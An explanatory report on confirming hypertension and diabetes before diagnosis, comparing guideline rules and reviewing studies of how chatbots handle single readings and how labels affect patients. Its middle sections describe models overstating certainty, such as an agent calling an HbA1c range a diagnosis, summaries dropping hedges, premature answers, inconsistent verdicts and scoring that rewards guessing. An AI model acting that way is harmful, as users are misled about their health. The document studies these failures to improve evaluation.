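For the European Society of Hypertension, Zeniodi and colleagues note that one visit can be enough if the hypertension is severe, which includes cases with symptoms, organ damage or existing cardiovascular disease. The European Society of Cardiology bases the timing of confirmation on the reading. At 160–179 systolic or 100–109 diastolic, it recommends confirmation as soon as possible, for example within a month. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2021 recommendation on hypertension is to screen adults in the clinic and to get readings from outside it before starting treatment.

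NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) gives the most detailed procedure for the clinic. When considering a diagnosis, staff measure blood pressure in both arms. If the readings still differ by more than 15 mmHg after a repeat, they use the arm with the higher reading. If the pressure is 140/90 or more, they take a second reading, and a third if the second is substantially different from the first. They record the lower of the last two readings and offer ambulatory monitoring if it is between 140/90 and 180/120.

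Recording the lower of two readings makes hypertension slightly harder to diagnose. If readings within one visit have a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, the lower of two is on average about 2 mmHg below the person's pressure during that visit. NICE also asks for a repeat only when the first reading is high. Someone whose usual clinic systolic pressure is 145 mmHg would have a first reading below 140 at about 31% of visits, assuming a standard deviation of 10 mmHg between visits, and might leave without another measurement. As a safeguard, NICE recommends measuring again within five years, or sooner if the pressure was close to 140/90.

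In the American guideline, Jones and colleagues say readings taken outside the clinic "may be reasonable" to look for masked hypertension in untreated people whose clinic readings are below 130/80. They don't recommend this for everyone, because nobody yet knows the best way to choose whom to check or how many false results would be acceptable.

### Cutoffs at home and over 24 hours

Pressure tends to be lower outside the clinic, so guidelines use separate cutoffs there. Each column below gives the averages, in mmHg, that Jones and colleagues treat as equivalent to the clinic pressure at the top:

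| Where and when | Clinic 120/80 | Clinic 130/80 | Clinic 140/90 | Clinic 160/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, or ambulatory by day | 120/80 | 130/80 | 135/85 | 145/90 |
| Ambulatory at night | 100/65 | 110/65 | 120/70 | 140/85 |
| Ambulatory over 24 hours | 115/75 | 125/75 | 130/80 | 145/90 |

The American cutoff for hypertension is the same at home and in the clinic. The European and British cutoff is 140/90 mmHg in the clinic and 135/85 mmHg at home. Jones and colleagues advise caution with all these equivalents, because the data come mainly from observational studies in Europe, Australia and Asia, with few from the United States.

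A home average of 132/78 would therefore be in the hypertension range under the American guideline, in the elevated range under the 2024 European one and below NICE's cutoff. Even an average of 137/86 wouldn't meet NICE's definition by itself, because NICE also requires a clinic pressure of at least 140/90. With a lower clinic pressure, the same home average would suggest masked hypertension.

None of these cutoffs is specific to pharmacy machines. Someone who types "132/78" into a chatbot needs to say where they measured it and whether it is one reading or an average.

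### How to measure at home

NICE's home protocol is precise enough for someone to follow without further instructions:

1. Sit quietly with the arm supported and use a cuff that fits.
2. Take two readings at least one minute apart.
3. Do this twice a day, ideally morning and evening, for at least four days and ideally seven.
4. Discard the first day's readings and average the rest.

A full week produces 28 readings, of which 24 count, and the four-day minimum leaves 12. ESC's *Management of Elevated Blood Pressure and Hypertension* (2025), a guide for patients, recommends nearly the same routine, but doesn't ask people to discard the first day's readings. After five minutes of rest, people take two readings one to two minutes apart, morning and evening, for at least three days and ideally seven. Both bodies recommend a validated monitor, one that has passed formal accuracy tests. Automatic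 monitors may be inaccurate for people with an irregular pulse, so NICE tells clinic staff to measure these patients' blood pressure manually.

For an ambulatory recording, the person wears a monitor during ordinary activities. Jones and colleagues describe readings every 15 to 30 minutes by day and every 30 to 60 minutes at night. NICE uses only the waking hours for diagnosis, and requires at least two readings an hour and the average of at least 14 readings. *Baxdrostat*, a review of a drug for treatment-resistant hypertension, gives a stricter standard for a full 24-hour recording, in which at least 70% of the scheduled readings must succeed, including at least 20 by day and seven at night.

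The guidelines disagree somewhat about whether ambulatory or home monitoring is better. NICE prefers ambulatory monitoring. Jones and colleagues prefer it for ruling out white-coat hypertension in people who take no blood pressure drugs, but they note that home monitoring is often more practical and that few studies show which method better predicts cardiovascular disease.

### When one measurement is enough or cannot wait

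One random glucose of at least 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) is enough to diagnose diabetes in someone with classic symptoms or a hyperglycaemic crisis, a medical emergency that takes two main forms. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe lack of insulin makes the body break down fat so fast that acids build up in the blood. In a hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, glucose rises extremely high and the person becomes severely dehydrated. An HbA1c test can help show how long glucose has been high, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

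A single random glucose reading is enough to diagnose diabetes only if the person also has classic symptoms of high blood glucose or is in a hyperglycemic crisis. Someone who feels well and gets a random glucose of 210 mg/dL after lunch still needs confirmatory tests.

Very high blood pressure calls for quick action, but whether it is an emergency depends mainly on signs of organ damage. NICE recommends that a specialist see a person the same day if their clinic pressure is 180/120 or higher and they have bleeding in the retina, swelling of the optic nerve or life-threatening symptoms such as new confusion, chest pain, signs of heart failure or acute kidney injury.

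Without those signs, someone at 180/120 or above needs tests for organ damage as soon as possible. If the tests find damage, NICE advises doctors to consider starting drugs immediately, without waiting for home or ambulatory results. If they don't, staff hold off on a diagnosis and either repeat the clinic measurement within seven days or arrange monitoring and a review within that time.

The American guideline makes a similar distinction above 180/120. Jones and colleagues replaced the older term "hypertensive urgency" with "severe hypertension" for people without acute organ damage. They recommend evaluating and treating these people as outpatients, by starting, restarting or increasing oral drugs in a timely manner. The European Society of Cardiology tells clinicians to rule out an emergency at 180/110 or above.

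### Different rules in pregnancy

The ordinary American blood pressure table excludes pregnant people. Pastore and colleagues note that hypertension in pregnancy starts at 140/90, so the pharmacy reading of 132/78 would be below the cutoff. But high readings in pregnancy require much faster action than usual. If a repeat within 15 minutes confirms a reading of at least 160 systolic or 110 diastolic, Jones and colleagues recommend drugs to bring the pressure below 160/110 within 30 to 60 minutes. At the same level, the European Society of Cardiology tells doctors to consider immediate admission to hospital. For less urgent readings, it suggests home or ambulatory monitoring, because white-coat and masked hypertension are more common in pregnancy.

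For diabetes in pregnancy, the American committee relies on plasma glucose because red cells turn over faster, which makes HbA1c misleading. One common test for gestational diabetes, done at 24 to 28 weeks, measures glucose before a 75-gram glucose drink and one and two hours after it. The cutoffs are 92, 180 and 153 mg/dL, in that order, and one value at or above its cutoff is enough for the diagnosis. A fasting glucose of 95 mg/dL, which is normal outside pregnancy, would therefore be enough to diagnose gestational diabetes in this test.

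### Measurements that do not count

Many people who ask a chatbot about their numbers got them from a device that guidelines don't accept for diagnosis. The American diabetes committee finds too little evidence to support using continuous glucose monitors, the sensors worn under the skin, to diagnose diabetes or prediabetes. A sensor reading of 130 mg/dL before breakfast is therefore a reason to get a laboratory test, but it can't count as one of the two abnormal results. The same is true of a finger-prick reading from a home meter.

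Rapid HbA1c devices give a result from a drop of blood within minutes. The committee accepts them for diagnosis only if the Food and Drug Administration has approved the device for that purpose and trained staff use it in a suitably certified laboratory. Many have clearance only for monitoring people who already have diabetes. For people with HIV, G6PD deficiency or another condition that distorts HbA1c, the committee tells clinicians to diagnose diabetes from plasma glucose instead.

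Jones and colleagues recommend against using watches and other cuffless devices to diagnose or treat high blood pressure. They cite a 2022 analysis in which cuffless systolic readings averaged 3.4 mmHg higher than reference readings, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.2 to 9.0. Large errors in opposite directions can average out to a small difference, and the devices and the methods of testing them varied widely.

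### Objections to the rules

Pastore and colleagues warn that the more demanding clinic protocols are hard to fit into a normal appointment, and that requiring readings on two separate occasions may delay diagnosis and treatment. Some people also never return for the second measurement.

The rules partly allow for this. The American diabetes committee accepts two different tests from one visit, so a person can have a confirmed diagnosis without coming back. Home blood pressure monitoring replaces a second clinic visit with a week of readings that the person can send in. A delay of a few weeks also matters least near the cutoff, where risk differs little on either side. Guidelines recommend faster action as readings rise.

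NICE updated a 2011 economic analysis with newer data on accuracy and again found that ambulatory monitoring was probably the most cost-effective way to diagnose hypertension. The monitoring requires equipment and trained staff, but NICE expects the savings from avoiding unnecessary treatment to outweigh the initial costs. The accuracy studies were mostly small, however, and their populations and protocols differed so much that they were hard to compare.

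NICE has recommended ambulatory monitoring since 2011, but its committee found in 2019 that the advice had been difficult to implement and that some areas still had no access to the devices. Patients with the same clinic reading could therefore get either a 24-hour monitor or another clinic measurement, depending on where they live.

A more fundamental objection to checking outside the clinic is that someone with high clinic readings but normal home readings (white-coat hypertension) might miss a treatment that would have helped. In the trials showing that blood pressure drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes, researchers adjusted doses according to clinic readings, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, and there are few data on what happens when white-coat hypertension is left untreated. Jones and colleagues still favour checking outside the clinic, because observational studies link white-coat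 hypertension to anything from no extra cardiovascular risk to a moderate increase, and consistently find a higher risk in people whose pressure is high both in and outside the clinic.

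## What language models do with one reading

A clinician who follows these guidelines would measure the pharmacy customer's blood pressure again before diagnosing hypertension. A chatbot usually has to answer from whatever the customer typed. It can go wrong in at least four ways, shown here with invented messages and answers:

| Failure | Message | Answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a range into a diagnosis | "My HbA1c is 5.8%." | "You have prediabetes." | One result in the range may not reflect the person's glucose |
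| Giving a false all-clear | "My blood pressure was 128/76." | "You don't have hypertension." | The person's usual pressure could easily be above the cutoff |
| Not asking how the person got the value | "My glucose is 112." | "That's prediabetes." | The result would be normal an hour after breakfast |
| Giving different verdicts on the same data | The same reading in two chats | "Normal" in one, "a bit high" in the other | Nothing about the person has changed |

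The little direct evidence of these failures consists mainly of one published conversation, a remark about some laboratory results and a few invented patients, and none of it gives an error rate. Larger studies measure related behavior, such as answering before asking for missing information, so applying their results to a single reading near a cutoff is an inference.

### From a range to a diagnosis

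The clearest example is a sample conversation in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Google research system that answers questions about people's health records and data from wearable devices. The system is built on Gemini 2.0. In the conversation, a 19-year-old asks whether to worry about an HbA1c of 6.2%. The agent correctly replies that the result is in the prediabetes range, but in the next paragraph it refers to "your prediabetes diagnosis", although nothing in the conversation shows that anyone has made one. It also recommends seeing a healthcare provider. When the user says the appointment is a month away, the agent suggests ways to address "your prediabetes" in the meantime, such as changes in diet and exercise.

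Random variation has a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, so 6.2% is about three standard deviations above the bottom of the prediabetes range, and this person's usual HbA1c is very likely in that range. Bias is a bigger concern than random variation, because iron-deficiency anaemia can raise HbA1c and the agent doesn't ask about it. A doctor could defend the label, since the American criteria don't require a second test for prediabetes, but the agent treats the diagnosis as already made.

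Heydari and colleagues present the conversation as an example and don't comment on the change of wording. In their introduction, they also say the agent should be able to interpret the question "Is a blood pressure of 137 over 83 fine?" Like the pharmacy customer's question, this one doesn't specify whether the figure is one reading or an average.

The agent's instructions may encourage firm labels. The researchers tell it to avoid vague phrases such as "slightly high" when summarizing a user's data, on the grounds that a blood biomarker is either in range or out of range. For a result near a cutoff, "slightly high" is more informative than either label. The instruction covers only summaries, so it may not have affected the HbA1c conversation. The clinicians who rated the summaries checked whether ranges and diagnoses were correct, but their rating form had no item on uncertainty.

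Another part of the same project applied a much stricter standard of evidence. In one test, a program comparing a user's activity after nights of less than four hours' sleep with activity after other nights had to report insufficient data if either group contained fewer than 30 days. When Gemini planned such analyses without the researchers' additions, it earned 5% of the available points for checking whether there were enough data. The full agent earned 67%. Developers can evidently build in this check, at least for questions about steps and sleep.

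The distinction between a range and a diagnosis is also easy to put in a prompt. *GlucoAgent* (2026) describes a system that predicts glucose levels, and one of its prompts includes a person with an HbA1c of 5.7%, exactly at the prediabetes cutoff. The prompt labels the result "prediabetes-range", adds that this is not a diagnosis, and instructs the model not to infer one. The model has to return 24 predicted glucose values, so the example doesn't show how it would explain the result to a person.

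*LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested an app that lets people ask GPT-4 about their medical records. Five doctors each asked the app seven questions about each of six synthetic patients, for 210 answers in total. The paper reports that the model mostly identified ranges correctly but sometimes called values excessively high when they were only marginally outside the normal range. It gives no count of these errors, and only 30 of the answers were to the question about laboratory values.

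To keep records short enough for the model, the app passed on only the most recent result of each kind. This made careful answers harder, because the model could not compare a marginal value with earlier ones, even if the patient's record contained them. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the doctors' remark is weak evidence about current models.

### Uncertainty lost in plain language

A chatbot may lose the caution in a report when it rewrites the report in plain language. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured this with 1,200 clinical documents, including discharge summaries and radiology reports. They used software to find 9,184 conditions and the words that showed how certain the writer was, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Three models then summarised the documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients. In half the tests, the researchers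 told the models to preserve uncertainty.

These are the ranges across the three models, counting only conditions that still appeared in the new text:

| Task | Told to preserve uncertainty? | Kept the original level of certainty | Made a definite claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for patients | No | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewriting for patients | Yes | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Summarising for clinicians | No | 43–46% | 38–42% |
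| Summarising for clinicians | Yes | 56–63% | 24–29% |

The models moved towards greater uncertainty only about 1% to 2% of the time, so their errors were heavily skewed towards greater certainty. Turning "in the prediabetes range" into "you have prediabetes" would be the same kind of change.

The percentages are rough. About a third of the original phrases stated that a condition was absent, as in "no evidence of pneumonia", so the results cover more than hedges. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the software's extractions and judged 82% correct. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google and Anthropic have since released newer versions to replace theirs.

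Models may recognise uncertainty better than they preserve it. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. They suggest that models learn from text in which writers have often removed hedges for simplicity, but their experiments didn't test this.

### All-clears just below a cutoff

*LLM-Based Support for Diabetes Diagnosis* (Gupta, Acharya and Pande, 2025) tested GPT-5 on invented patients, some with results near the diagnostic cutoffs. One patient had a fasting glucose of 96 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 5.5%. GPT-5 classified the patient as normal and added "no diabetes or prediabetes", which matched the answer key.

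A fasting glucose of 96 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 5.5% are both in the normal range, but they are too close to the cutoffs to rule out prediabetes. If fasting glucose has a total coefficient of variation of 6.2%, someone whose usual level is 102 mg/dL will get a reading of 96 or less on about 17% of mornings. The HbA1c makes prediabetes less likely, although it is only a little over one standard deviation below the cutoff.

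Another invented patient uploaded a week of fasting home glucose readings that ranged from 95 to 105 mg/dL. In the answer key, these readings were normal and needed no alert. GPT-5's reply to the patient was likewise that the levels looked good and no action was needed. Yet a laboratory reading of 100 to 105 would be in the prediabetes range, and the cutoff of 100 is the midpoint of this patient's range. These readings don't rule out prediabetes, although diagnosing it would take a laboratory test.

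### Answering without asking

The pharmacy customer's message leaves out earlier readings, rest, arm position and cuff size. A model could ask about them or answer at once. Premature closure means committing to a conclusion before having enough information to support it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) measured it in DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

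Their main test used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. In 181, important context was missing but nothing suggested danger. In another 180, context was missing and the situation might be urgent. Of the remaining 500, half had enough context for a direct answer and half called for some expression of uncertainty.

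The rate of premature closure ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1 on the low-risk questions with missing context, and from 5% to 36% on the potentially urgent ones. The low-risk group made up 21% of the conversations but, on average, more than half of the failures.

This contrast arises partly because failure was defined differently for the two kinds of question. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without asking for more information, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the person to suitable care. A model that told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would therefore pass without asking any questions, so the lower failure rate on urgent questions doesn't show that models ask more questions when the danger is greater. Handler and colleagues suggest that training data contain stronger cues for urgency than for missing information, but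 they didn't test this explanation.

A message about 132/78 resembles the low-risk group, because it omits a lot and contains no sign of danger. But the paper reports no separate results for blood pressure or blood tests, so it doesn't show that models mishandle 73% to 96% of such messages. Its definition of premature closure is also strict. A model could usefully tell the customer that the reading is in the stage 1 range, that one reading can't settle the question, and how to measure at home. That answer could still count as premature closure if the model didn't ask for anything.

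The prompts probably affected the rates as well. In the ordinary condition, the researchers told models to act as an experienced physician and give a "clear, direct" response, which may have discouraged questions. A safety prompt added instructions to recommend immediate care when necessary and to express uncertainty when information was lacking. It reduced premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points across the 861 conversations:

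| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% |

When a question contained enough context, the models asked for clarification or urged further care only 3.5% of the time on average with either prompt, so changing the prompt didn't make them needlessly cautious.

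Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also judged the answers. The main results use the judgments of GPT-5.4, which had the lowest failure rate of the five models tested. The two judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement doesn't show that doctors would agree with either. Newer models have replaced all five, so the percentages may no longer hold.

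Some newer evidence suggests that more reasoning doesn't solve the problem. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed open-weight (downloadable) models 1,050 published cases, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. Seven models took the test both with and without extended reasoning. They chose before the evidence was sufficient in 25% to 99% of cases without it, depending on the model, and each model did so in at least 94% of cases with it.

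Answering early also led to mistakes. When the researchers made models wait until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points in the cases the models had originally answered too soon. The researchers kept only cases in which three other AI models agreed on when the evidence became sufficient. These cases also had a definite answer that eventually became clear, whereas someone whose usual systolic pressure is 130 may never get one, however many readings they take.

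GPT-5 did better in *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 500 medical exam questions, with and without a warning that some information might be missing. It was the only model whose stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy, which stayed between 82% and 84%. The warnings didn't change the facts of each question, so a model that ignored them wasn't necessarily overconfident. A blood pressure reading with no history is a harder test because information is actually missing.

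### Different verdicts on the same data

In January 2026, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. ChatGPT first gave him an F, according to the column, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. After Fowler added medical records, the grade rose to D. When he repeated the question, the grades ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave grades from C to B−.

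OpenAI could not reproduce the large swings. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations. It said it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic responded that chatbot outputs naturally vary. Only a limited group of test users had the ChatGPT feature at the time, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report*, so the column describes an early version.

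Fowler's test involved millions of measurements and asked for a letter grade for heart health, which has no agreed definition, so it is poor evidence about how ChatGPT would handle a single reading of 132/78, which has a published category. However, Fowler's recorded resting heart rate shifted with each new watch, and ChatGPT still treated the data as a clear sign of health. A person who buys a new blood pressure monitor could see a similar shift and get a similarly mistaken explanation.

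A model can also give inconsistent answers because the normal range it uses varies. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* (Meyer, Schömig and Streichert, 2025) reports the results of repeatedly asking three OpenAI models for the normal ranges of laboratory tests. Across 47 tests, the upper limit had a median coefficient of variation of about 16%. The answers varied least for well-standardised tests, so they probably vary less than this for glucose and HbA1c. GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, varied much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo but is now outdated itself.

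The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested how rewriting a case in a different style changed models' advice on where and how urgently to seek care. To make sure that the meaning hadn't changed, one analysis used only cases in which most clinicians gave the same answer to both versions. Even then, colourful language reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on one question from 78.5% to 67.1%. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, lost only 1.3 percentage points on average across all the rewritten versions. By analogy, some models might answer "132/78, should I be freaking out?" differently from a calmly worded message about the same reading.

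The order of information can have an even larger effect. Feng and colleagues rearranged the early findings in each case without changing any of them, and 29% to 53% of the final outcomes changed. A user who mentions an old reading of 118/74 before today's 132/78 could conceivably get a different answer from one who mentions it afterwards.

### Tests that reward a diagnosis

The study by Gupta and colleagues also shows how a test can count a premature diagnosis as correct. One of their patients had a fasting glucose of 118 mg/dL and an HbA1c of 6.6%. The answer key classifies this patient as having diabetes because it requires only one of the two values to reach its cutoff. Under the American Diabetes Association's rules, a clinician would repeat the HbA1c and base the diagnosis on the second result.

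GPT-5 gave the expected label but also recommended a repeat test and suggested checking for anaemia or a haemoglobin variant, which made its response better than the answer key. The prompt had told it to choose "normal", "prediabetes" or "diabetes" strictly according to the cutoffs, so the label is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would answer an ordinary user.

GPT-5 made the opposite mistake with a patient whose fasting glucose was 132 mg/dL and whose HbA1c was 6.9%. Two different tests in the diabetes range confirm the diagnosis, but GPT-5 again recommended repeating them. The researchers counted both answers as correct because both labels matched. Scoring the advice about confirmation would have shown that GPT-5 gave it whether or not the patient needed it.

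Simple scoring can also reward guesses. Suppose a correct label earns one point, while a wrong label and a request for another test both earn nothing. A model that considers diabetes 50% likely will average half a point by choosing "diabetes" and zero by asking for another test, so it should always guess. Now suppose a wrong label costs c points. If p is the chance that the label is right, choosing it is worthwhile only when:

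p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong label is one point, the model should choose a label only if it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is three points, it should be more than 75% sure. But a penalty can't fix an answer key that treats one high result as a diagnosis, because the model can then be certain which label will earn the point.

HealthBench uses a more flexible method. According to Handler and colleagues, physicians write separate criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A response can therefore earn points for asking for missing context and lose them for an unjustified claim. A response that earns 8 of 10 possible points but incurs a 3-point penalty scores 50%. A model could earn points for asking how the customer measured 132/78 if the physicians included a criterion for it.

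Developers can also use a test's scoring to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 30 medical benchmarks, eight of which have separate training questions and can be used directly for such training. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100 yes-or-no checks as a training reward and improved the HealthBench scores of Qwen models by up to 67%.

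These results show that scoring rules can change how models answer, but not that label-based tests caused the errors in Google's agent or any other system. To test that, researchers could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for correct labels and the other for justified confidence, and compare their answers about the same readings. The *Medmarks* collection already includes HealthBench and a test of clinical reasoning under uncertainty, so developers don't have to rely only on questions with one correct label.

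### Testing values across a cutoff

A better test would change a reading in small steps and track the answer. Researchers could start with the message "My blood pressure was 120/72 at the pharmacy, do I have hypertension?" and raise the systolic value by 1 mmHg at a time until it reaches 140. A diastolic value of 72 stays well clear of the American cutoff of 80. Each part of the answer should respond differently:

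| Part of the answer | Correct behaviour as systolic pressure rises from 120 to 140 |
|---|---|
| American range for the reading | Changes from elevated to stage 1 at 130 |
| Chance that the usual systolic pressure is 130 or more | Rises gradually |
| Diagnosis of hypertension | Remains unsupported throughout |

In the example population with a mean of 125 mmHg, the chance that the usual systolic pressure is at least 130 rises from 39% after a reading of 129 to 43% after a reading of 130. If a model's answer changes from "you're fine" at 129 to "you have hypertension" at 130, it greatly overstates this difference. The exact percentages depend partly on the user's age. If the message doesn't give an age, researchers should score whether the model's confidence rises smoothly with the reading, rather than whether it matches one percentage.

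Researchers should measure a model's confidence in two ways. In some conversations, they could ask the model for a percentage. In others, they could let it answer freely and have people who can't see the reading judge how certain the answer sounds. A model might give a sensible percentage when asked but still use a blunt label in ordinary conversation, much as Gemini recognised uncertain phrases better than it preserved them.

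Each message has to be tested in many separate conversations because a model's answers vary. If a model gives a diagnosis half the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 conversations has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Twenty conversations are enough to detect a jump from 10% to 90%, but estimating one rate to within 5 points would take nearly 400. Fitting a curve to all 21 readings would use the data better than comparing each pair of neighbouring readings.

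The curve should be steeper if the message gives an average of readings from several days. If a model's answer is equally uncertain for a single reading of 132 and for a several-day average of 132, the model isn't using the extra readings.

Researchers have already used parts of this design in hospital settings. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a patient's current evidence fixed and changed only an earlier risk estimate, using five values from 10% to 90%. For one outcome, the need for mechanical ventilation, 4,580 patient snapshots produced 22,900 answers. The researchers checked whether the model's new estimate ever fell as the earlier one rose. The same check would work with an earlier blood pressure reading.

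*DeVisE* (2025) comes closer to testing a reading in steps. It changes vital signs in hospital notes and checks whether predictions move consistently in the expected direction. It also found that changing a patient's recorded gender or race had little effect on the average predicted length of stay, but that predictions changed category more often near decision boundaries. Averaging over all readings could similarly hide problems close to a cutoff.

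For some messages, a model's answer should change suddenly when the value reaches the cutoff. If a user reports classic symptoms of diabetes and versions of the message raise the random glucose from 190 to 210 mg/dL, the model should recognise that the value meets the guideline criterion for diabetes at 200. It should still recommend prompt medical care at 198. Without symptoms, no value in that range is enough for a diagnosis. Another set of messages could pair an HbA1c of 6.6% from last month with a new result that varies from 6.3% to 6.7%. Once the new result reaches 6.5%, the model should explain that the two results together meet the criteria for diabetes. Messages like these would catch a model that avoids mistakes by hedging every answer.

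The test should also include changes that make no medical difference, such as anxious wording or a different unit. A user who reports an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol should get the same interpretation as one who reports 6.5%.

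## What a wrong label or a false all-clear costs

A chatbot could be wrong if it tells the pharmacy customer "you have hypertension" or "you're fine" after one reading of 132/78. A wrong label can bring worry, expense and drugs the person doesn't need, while a false all-clear can delay treatment that would have prevented a stroke. The evidence on both harms comes mostly from people who got their results from doctors or screening programmes, not chatbots.

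### Learning that you have hypertension

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a study of Canadian steelworkers, *Increased absenteeism from work after detection and labeling of hypertensive patients* (Haynes, Sackett and colleagues, 1978). Absence rose by 5.2 days a year, or 80%, among workers after screening detected their high blood pressure, compared with a 9% rise among employees generally. The standard error was 2.3 days, so the true rise could plausibly be between about 1 and 10 days.

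Drug side effects probably don't explain this. Among men who hadn't known they had hypertension, later absence was unrelated to whether they started treatment or how high their blood pressure was. That suggests some of them stayed home because they had been told they had hypertension.

*Effects of labelling on income, work and social function among hypertensive employees* (Johnston, Gibson and colleagues, 1984) compared 230 of these steelworkers with 230 matched coworkers who had normal blood pressure over five years. Absence stayed higher among the men with hypertension for four years. In the fifth year they earned Can$1,093 less on average, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before screening. But men who already knew about their hypertension also lost income, so a new label can't be the whole explanation.

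Later reviews are more reassuring. *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label* (Sims, Michaleff and colleagues, 2023) found four studies that compared absence from work in the year before and the year after screening. Together they showed no significant difference between people who received a label and people who didn't. In one study, absence rose by 2.4 days with a label and 1.3 without. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Evidence Summary* calls the evidence on absence mixed. It covers 13 studies of the harms of screening for hypertension, with 5,150 participants, and finds no loss of quality of life or added distress. Most of those studies are more than 20 years old.

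Anxiety rises at first after an abnormal result. Sims and colleagues pooled five studies that used an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Just after the results, people with abnormal results scored 7.3 points higher than people with normal ones. By three months the gap had shrunk to 1 or 2 points, depending on the statistical method. Part of the initial gap was relief among people with normal results, which a false all-clear would also provide. The review also covers screening for foetal abnormalities, which is probably more frightening than a borderline blood pressure reading. In a study of osteoporosis screening, anxiety rose but stayed in the normal range.

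*The relationship between affective symptoms and hypertension* (Tikhonoff, Hardy and colleagues, 2016) did find a lasting association in British people born in 1946. Those who knew at 53 that they had hypertension had 2.4 times the odds (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.4) of anxiety or depression symptoms at 60 to 64, compared with people whose hypertension had gone unnoticed. The researchers adjusted for symptoms at 53 and for treatment, but people who see doctors often are more likely to get a diagnosis and may differ in other ways.

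Most people in these studies had high readings by the standards of the time, and some benefited from treatment. Someone who is wrongly labelled has the same worry but is less likely to benefit.

### The prediabetes label

Aungle and Langer (2024), in *The borderline effect for diabetes*, asked 260 Americans to imagine getting two HbA1c results 0.1 percentage points apart. The worry they expected to feel hardly changed between 5.5% and 5.6%, both labelled normal, but rose from 3.7 to 4.4 on a six-point scale between 5.6% and 5.7%, where the label becomes "prediabetic". The change from 5.6% to 5.7% didn't affect how much they thought they could do to prevent diabetes.

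Aungle and Langer then looked at the records of patients at a Boston hospital:

| First HbA1c | Label | Later developed diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | Normal | 50 of 2,037 (2.5%) |
| 5.6% | Normal | 59 of 2,042 (2.9%) |
| 5.7% | Prediabetes | 80 of 1,942 (4.1%) |
| 5.8% | Prediabetes | 99 of 1,738 (5.7%) |

The paper suggests that the label may be self-fulfilling, because patients with an HbA1c of 5.7% developed diabetes significantly more often than those at 5.6%. But the increase from 5.7% to 5.8% was larger, even though both readings carry the same label. A risk that climbs faster as HbA1c rises would produce this pattern even if the label had no effect. Doctors may also test people with prediabetes more often and so find more diabetes. The paper reports no such differences before 2003, when the label was introduced, but it had only 466 patients from that period. At the later rates,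 about 17 of them would have developed diabetes, which is far too few to test whether the label had an effect.

Interviews show that reactions to a prediabetes diagnosis vary widely. In *Navigating Prediabetes in a Foreign Country*, Chinese-speaking immigrants in Australia described shock and anxiety, and two began compulsively checking their glucose at mealtimes. Interviewees in *Should I Take Prediabetes Seriously or Not* ranged from unconcerned to very worried, and the paper concludes that a clear explanation of the diagnosis can prompt people to change their habits.

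### Just above and just below a cutoff

Because readings vary by chance, people with readings just above a cutoff are much like people with readings just below it, except that only the first group gets a label. Comparing the two groups, a method called regression discontinuity, therefore comes close to a randomised experiment. It helps assess the effects of both a wrong label and a false all-clear, because it shows what the label did for people above the cutoff and what people below it missed.

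In *What Difference Does a Diagnosis Make?*, Alalouf, Miller and Wherry (2024) applied the method to the HbA1c cutoff of 6.5%, using records from a large American insurer. A diagnosis at the cutoff added $1,097 a year to spending on diabetes drugs and related care, and the increase lasted all six years of the study. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that blood sugar improved only in the first year. They found no improvement in weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, mortality, diet or exercise, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

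Among patients whose first HbA1c was in the diabetes range, more than 15% had exactly 6.5%, the diagnostic cutoff. Alalouf and colleagues estimate that lowering the cutoff to 6.4% would cost at least $2.4 billion a year in the United States.

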